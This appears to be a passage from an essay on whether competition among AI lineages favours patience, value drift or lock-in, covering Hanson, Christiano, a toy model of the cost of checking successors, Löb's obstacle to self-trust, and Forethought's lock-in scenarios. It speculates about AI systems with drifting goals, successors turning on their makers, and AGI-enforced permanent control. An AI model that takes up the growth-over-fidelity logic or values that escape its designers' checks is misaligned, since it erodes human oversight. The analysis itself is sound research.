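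Hanson expects this to happen to artificial minds as well as biological ones, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If a world democracy decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing the government, and if an autocrat decided, it would favour those who won the autocrat's approval.

He also warns against mistaking the spread of a habit for evolutionary success. If someone persuades the world to use more purple, but the traits that made her promote it are dying out, purple will eventually decline too. The warning has less force when designers choose their successors' values, because if other people give their successors a taste for purple, the taste no longer depends on her descendants.

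Christiano's argument contains a reply to the main prediction. Hanson writes that selection favours values that are "roughly behaviorally-equivalent" to wanting many descendants. A patient agent that wants happy galaxies fits this description, because it wants resources and successors as a means to that end. It has to reason one step further than an agent that simply wants descendants, which should be easy for a capable planner but might be impossible for an animal or a simple program.

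The two agents act differently when it is time to use their resources. Hanson points out that those who use them for anything other than competing will become a declining fraction of the future. This matters to a patient altruist only if there is still something left to compete for, so the disagreement depends on whether competition ever ends. The only way he sees to end it is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and would last only until that civilisation met aliens. He thinks such a civilisation might slowly rot, and does not consider the approach worth its drawbacks.

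In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson allows that there may be many possible equilibria, including some where maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long. In his earlier *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the character of future settlers also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A settled region with secure borders could be one of the equilibria Hanson allows for, but only if its neighbours had nothing to gain by attacking it.

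### Before patient agents take over

Even if patience eventually prevails, other values might disappear first. One commenter on Christiano's 2013 argument doubted that people could build far-sighted agents with stable values in time. Many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs made of loosely connected rules of thumb. Stable agents might also be too inefficient to compete with other designs, even if they could survive under a single authority. Part of that inefficiency could come from checking successors carefully, so selection may work against such checks.

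Christiano replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only through some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He also acknowledged that his argument had not addressed the important ways values could change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this at more than 50%, but not 90%. His argument about the long run is sound, but an early irreversible victory would prevent the long run he describes.

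A later writer in the same debate treated adaptive values and strategic patience as substitutes. A system can do well because it wants what makes it fit, or because it wants something else but plans far enough ahead to do what fitness requires. The writer expected early AI systems to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans, so selection would act mostly on their values at first and on their strategic ability later.

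Values could therefore erode during the early period and then stop eroding. Suppose the first AI systems care slightly about people, and this slows their growth enough that the ratio of caring to uncaring systems falls by 5% each generation. If patient planners arrive after ten generations, the ratio will be 60% of its starting value. If they arrive after 100, it will be 0.6%. The mixture would then stay the same, so the lost concern would not recover. Designers who wanted the concern to survive would do better to shorten the early period than to rely on selection afterwards.

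### Patient is not the same as altruistic

Christiano expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, but selection for patience does not establish this. Blume and Easley's successful traders care only about their own consumption, and they win because they live forever and are willing to wait. Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself to die out, at least on a narrow view of personal identity. That is plausible for mortals, but an emulation that expected to run for a million years could be entirely selfish and extremely patient.

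His case for altruism therefore depends on which values patient agents hold at the start. In the Price equation, a value that doesn't affect fitness can still spread if it is correlated with one that increases it. If 30% of patient agents and 10% of impatient ones are altruists, and patient agents go from 1% of the population to 99%, the share of altruists rises from about 10% to about 30%. The share would fall if altruism were more common among impatient agents.

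Christiano believed that people's values, apart from their near-term interests, resemble the moral views they profess. He expected a bargain among everyone's long-term values to be perhaps 10 times worse, by his own values, than his ideal, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mainly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

A 2024 fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk objected that religious and political fanatics also care about the distant future. In the fellow's model, altruists with a long-term outlook start as 1% of the population, fanatics start as 0.2%, and everyone else is short-sighted. The altruists spread 50% faster than the short-sighted majority, and the fanatics spread 20% faster than the altruists. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls as the fanatics take over.

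These growth rates are invented, and the critic concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outgrow altruists forever. In another of the critic's examples, altruists start at 5% of the population and grow steadily, while ten fanatical groups take turns growing in short bursts. One fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists can still outgrow them all over time because each fanatical group shrinks between bursts. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly in times of fear and declined later, so their fastest periods are a poor guide to their long-run growth.

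The critic also argues that people who care about the distant future may be more reluctant to take drastic action, because they know that their predictions and values may be wrong and that the stakes are high. A short-sighted ruler who redesigns a country's institutions for her own benefit may have no such doubts, and the institutions may outlast her. Patient agents can be cautious and still accumulate resources, so caution need not disadvantage them as a weaker economy would. But it becomes dangerous if someone less careful can bring about *lock-in*, a state in which the values that steer a civilisation stay fixed for a very long time.

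Christiano has another reason for optimism. He thinks people who deliberately try to make the world good create many times more value than people with unrelated aims, so altruists could account for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Selfish agents would have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure they were happy. This argument works if the other 99% of resources go to roughly neutral uses. If patient fanatics used a tenth of that 99% to make others suffer, the altruists' 1% might not be nearly enough to compensate.

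## Lineages that cannot cheaply check their successors

Christiano's argument that competition favours patience and little else assumes that agents can pass on their values using almost no resources. If checking a successor takes substantial resources, equally patient agents may not be equally fit, because some values are harder to pass on than others. An agent that wants the galaxy to contain one particular kind of happy life has to make sure that its successors want the same. An agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip the check and put those resources into growth.

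### The case for continued competition

One essayist developed this point into a general argument against decoupling, which starts from three possible futures. In the first, a single AI system improves itself until it has no rivals, keeps its original goal throughout and reshapes the universe to suit that goal. In the second, many AI systems design ever better successors that share their makers' values exactly, so the starting mix of values lasts for good. In the third, designers can't pass on their values exactly, so values keep changing through inheritance, accident and competition. The essayist thought that most alignment researchers assumed one of the first two futures, and gave the third a probability of more than 30%.

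People already make sacrifices to protect their values from change. Some donate to charity while they are young because they fear losing the wish to give, and some devout people avoid learning things that might shake their faith. An agent that doubts its copies' loyalty will make fewer of them. Several countries lost control of colonies that later became very influential, and the essayist counts that influence partly as a success for the parent countries that took the risk.

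The essayist calls agents "autopoietic" if their actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of agents similar to themselves. Such agents gain power by definition, whatever their motives. Agents that copy themselves closely will have more descendants like themselves, but agents that tolerate differences can do less checking and experiment more boldly. The best level of fidelity may therefore be below the maximum. If it is, values will keep varying, and selection will be able to act on the differences.

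The historical evidence for this is thin. The essayist observes that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. A critic replied that authoritarian rulers must work against innate human desires, and that people flee when they can. An AI designer might not face either problem.

### An illustrative model

Invented numbers show how a best level of fidelity can arise. Suppose a lineage spends a share *c* of its resources on checking its successors and the rest on making them. Without checks, 10% of successors have values that their designer didn't intend. Each additional 1% of resources spent on checking cuts the remaining failure rate by about 39%, so that

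fidelity = 1 − 0.1e^(−50c)

The number of successors with the original values then grows in proportion to (1 − c) × fidelity.

| Share spent on checking | Fidelity | Relative growth of the original values |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 0.900 |
| 1% | 93.9% | 0.930 |
| 3.2% | 98.0% | 0.948 |
| 5% | 99.2% | 0.942 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.899 |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 0.800 |

Growth peaks when the lineage devotes about 3.2% of its resources to checking and accepts a failure rate of 2%. A lineage that devotes 10% almost eliminates failures, but its values spread slightly more slowly than those of a lineage that never checks. Even under the best policy, successors with unintended values make up half the lineage after 34 generations if they multiply as fast as the rest.

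A lineage that is indifferent to its successors' values uses no resources on checking, and every successor counts as a success, so its relative growth is 1. If it and the best careful lineage start at the same size, then after 13 generations the careful lineage's original values will have half as many holders as the indifferent lineage has members. After 100 generations, they will have about 0.5% as many.

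The gap narrows when checking takes fewer resources. The next table shows the best policy when each unit spent on checks is as effective as ten or a hundred units in the first version.

| Cost of checking | Best share to spend | Fidelity | Relative growth | Generations to fall to half the indifferent lineage's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.2% | 98.0% | 0.948 | 13 |
| One tenth | 0.8% | 99.8% | 0.990 | 70 |
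| One hundredth | 0.12% | 99.98% | 0.9986 | 480 |

When checking successors takes fewer resources, careful lineages check more thoroughly, use less on checking overall, and fall behind indifferent rivals more slowly. They still fall behind, so the number of generations matters as much as the resources checking requires. One critic of the essay expected only a handful of generations before AI systems learned to pass on their values reliably. If checking took as many resources as originally assumed, a careful lineage would still be 77% as large as its indifferent rival after five generations.

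The model also assumes that a failed successor is merely wasted, but such a successor might attack its maker. If each failure also destroyed four loyal successors, the best policy would be to spend 6.3% on checks and reach a fidelity of 99.6%. An indifferent lineage would also have some reason to check for this danger, since successors that destroy one another do not add to its influence.

### Whether indifference is heritable

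The comparison so far assumes that an indifferent agent's successors are also indifferent. But an agent that doesn't care what its successors value might easily create some with definite aims that they want to protect. Those successors would start checking their own successors, so their lineage would no longer save that effort. Selection can favour indifference only if indifference is heritable, as Lewontin's third condition requires.

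In the model, indifference grows more slowly than the careful lineage's values if more than about 5.2% of an indifferent agent's successors turn out to care. If indifference were as fragile as any other value, 10% of those successors would turn out to care, so indifference would grow more slowly.

The argument is stronger for broad values than for complete indifference. Many different successors would satisfy an agent that wants the future to contain curious, cooperative minds of some kind, so fewer would fail by accident. If only 2% failed without any checks, such an agent should do almost no checking, and its values would grow at a relative rate of 0.98. It would outgrow an agent with a narrow aim, and its successors could also inherit its values.

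This matters for proposals to build AI systems that first compete freely for resources and later use them as people wish. Such a system would have to keep one specific aim through a long series of drastic changes to itself, while its rivals accepted whatever changes worked. The essayist concludes that the strongest form of these proposals would fail if competition continued. The same pressure would work against fanatical AI systems with a narrow goal. The essayist guesses that a future shaped by the winners would be about 10% as good as one in which people stayed in control. The essayist suggests trying to create AI systems whose flourishing people would welcome for its own sake.

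### Whether checking stays expensive

The critic imagined AI systems a thousand years after machines surpass people, when they are taking stars apart for materials. Verifying a successor would take a trivial share of their computing power, while a successor that turned against its maker would be a disaster. They could use ten times the computing power necessary and double-check everything. The critic also argued that most of the work would be needed only once, because a system that had worked out how to give a successor its values could reuse the method.

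A lineage that gave up half its resources once would stay at half the size of its rival, but one that spends resources on checks in every generation keeps falling further behind.

The essayist replied that the problem gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligent system could almost certainly work out in five minutes how to align a mind of human size, but perhaps not how to align another superintelligence. A neural network that had come to want paperclips, and wished to build an improved version of itself for specialised hardware, might know no more than a human researcher about how its own weights produce that desire. Neither side has evidence about systems this advanced. The critic's case is stronger if designs eventually stop changing much, and the essayist's is stronger if each generation uses an architecture that earlier methods of checking don't fit.

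The essayist also conjectured, in an appendix labelled as speculation, that lineages do better at new frontiers with looser control over their successors. A frontier might be a region of unclaimed space or a new class of ideas, such as a different kind of processor or neural network. Resources there are plentiful, so lineages that expand recklessly do well, and unfamiliar surroundings make a successor's behaviour harder to verify. Far from any frontier, the supply of resources is fixed, so the average lineage can't grow and the best level of fidelity should be higher.

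In the checking model, plentiful resources do not by themselves favor careful or careless lineages, because they multiply the growth of both equally. Unfamiliarity changes the best policy by making checks less effective. If the same spending on checks achieves only a fifth as much, the best policy is to spend about 0.9% and accept a fidelity of 91%. Lineages should therefore check less where checking is hardest. A race for territory would strengthen this effect, because a settler that stops to inspect its probes may lose the next star to someone else.

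### A logical obstacle to trust

A designer might hope to avoid repeated checks by proving that its successors will always act well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified an obstacle to such proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, a pattern that repeats over the generations like tiles across a floor.

A designer that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe may want to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The designer can't examine every action the successor might take, so it needs a general principle that any action the successor proves to be safe is safe.

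Löb's theorem, published in 1955, makes this principle unusable. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a proof system trusts itself about a statement, it can immediately prove that statement. In symbols, with T for the proof system and S for the statement,

if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S

Now let S be "this action is safe". A designer that accepted the principle for every action could prove that every action was safe, so its proofs would not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

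The designer could instead approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, has a similar limit. If ZFC is consistent, it can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent, but not that all of them together are.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the designer has to affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. The problem is easier if the first agent keeps the power to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it may not rewrite certain parts of its own code. But a lineage with that restriction misses any improvements that rewriting those parts would have allowed.

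*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead uses a logic that makes only weak assumptions about agents' beliefs. Agents in this logic don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem can't be derived. This prevents the contradiction, but it gives an agent no more reason than before to trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

Probabilistic reasoning is a more promising approach. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

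Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its plan for every situation at once. They assume the world is "fair", meaning the agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues point out that this agent doesn't have to trust anyone, because it has already chosen everything its later self will do. A realistic designer makes a successor because it can't work out all the answers in advance. So they also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself.

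Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. On the second try, it should press green only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that it pressed green the first time. An agent that expects the worst of itself will press red and win $5 less than it could have. To prove that this kind of agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never falls into such traps, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. They also explore weaker assumptions, but present all their results as sketches.

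The assumption of fairness also excludes much of what happens in a competitive economy. Demski and colleagues' example of unfairness is punishing an agent for the kind of processor it runs on. Markets do this constantly, because a system that does the same work on cheaper hardware can charge less. A lineage under such pressure has good reason to replace its own design, even if that design would be stable in a fair world.

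High fidelity is possible despite the logical obstacle. Parents and companies have never had proofs about their successors, and an AI designer could also rely on evidence. But evidence leaves some chance of error in each generation, so the designer must still decide how much checking is worth the effort.

### Copying the original

A designer can avoid most of these problems by copying an existing system instead of designing a new one. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would make lock-in technically feasible. The paper claims that AGI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and that institutions run by AGI could then pursue them competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

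The preservation part of this argument relies on ordinary digital storage. Suppose that each bit in a stored copy has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping between inspections. If the owner keeps three copies and restores each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if at least two copies fail at the same place. The chance of this is about one in 330,000 for each bit. With seven copies, it is about one in 29 billion. A modest increase in storage therefore makes preservation much more reliable, whereas in the checking model each further reduction in failures required more of the lineage's resources.

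The goals of current AI systems, so far as they have any, depend on the whole network and on how it interprets the world. If the goals were stored in a separate file, an owner could preserve them by leaving that file alone while improving the rest of the system. Because they aren't, an owner who wants to preserve them has to keep the whole system, including the gaps in its knowledge.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a dominant government could enforce the same constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make all military and police robots obey it. It would store copies of the original AGI in several places and, as the working versions learned and changed, reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.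 The paper compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Harris's locked copies also last because they never change, but they win by growing, while the guardians of Forethought's constitution would preserve it by stopping anything else from growing. This enforcement removes the advantage of lineages that skip checks. A designer that saved 3% by skipping them would gain nothing if the guardians confiscated its successors. The guardians' inspections would use resources too, but if they taxed everyone equally to cover them, no lineage would gain on another.

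The weakest step is using the original as a judge. If technology keeps advancing, an old system will eventually have to assess minds far more capable than itself, which may know how to satisfy it without sharing its goals. The guardians could forbid such minds, but only if nobody outside their control was building them. Forethought expects this difficulty to fade as civilisation runs out of major inventions. The guardians would then face no new kinds of mind and few other surprises.

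### From temporary control to lock-in

Forethought describes other ways for values to last. Rulers could live indefinitely. They could also design citizens who sincerely approved of the government, so that it would not need to spy on anyone. People could alter their own minds to make a belief immune to evidence. A religious zealot might do this out of devotion, and others under social pressure.

Even well-meaning designers might fix too many of their successors' values. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Forethought suggests that moral progress may work similarly. A society that gave all its successors the moral views of the day would lose this source of correction, even without a dictator.

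Lock-in can begin without a plan to last forever. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving the first period, and the risk halves each time the period doubles. Their chance of lasting forever is then about 81%. Even if the risk stayed at 10% per period, they would have a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, or more than ten million years. These long survival times depend mostly on each period being twice as long as the last, and nobody knows whether real rulers could achieve that.

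Forethought estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a judgement rather than a calculation. About two-thirds of the variance would remain, so a good deal could still change after this century.

Without early lock-in, values might diverge even if nobody competed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a walk. People who leave the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Technology could make values diverge further by letting people redesign their minds and consult very different AI advisers. Someone who wanted to keep reflecting would not want successors with exactly her present values. If some of the resulting values were better for growth than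 others, selection would have plenty of variation to act on.

### Conditions for lock-in and continued selection

The most important factor is probably how often a lineage has to trust a new kind of mind. Copying an old mind is easy and nearly exact, so a billion copies may carry less risk than one redesign. If a lineage falls behind its rival by 5.2% at each redesign, it will be about 0.5% of the rival's size after 100 redesigns. If it falls behind by only 0.14% each time, it will still be 87% as large. Selection against careful lineages therefore requires a long run of new designs that are both profitable and hard to check. Lock-in becomes much more likely once old designs can compete with anything new.

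The second condition is whether a faster-growing lineage can turn its growth into control over the others. A single authority could prevent this, and so could weapons that favour defenders. Forethought argues that if settled star systems were easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at about 80%. If it did, careful lineages would keep what they held, even if careless ones claimed more of what was left.

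Values could therefore stay locked in across the settled regions while selection keeps changing them at the frontier. The essayist doubts that even a single authority could end competition completely, because its departments would still compete with each other and settlers travelling near light speed would be hard to govern. Those settlers would matter less if the authority had already claimed everything within their reach.

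Selection looks more likely to continue while AI companies replace their models every few months and can't fully explain how the models work, and lock-in looks more likely once designs have settled and the available territory has owners. Neither outcome is certain, because a government could impose lock-in early, before anyone had learned to check successors well.
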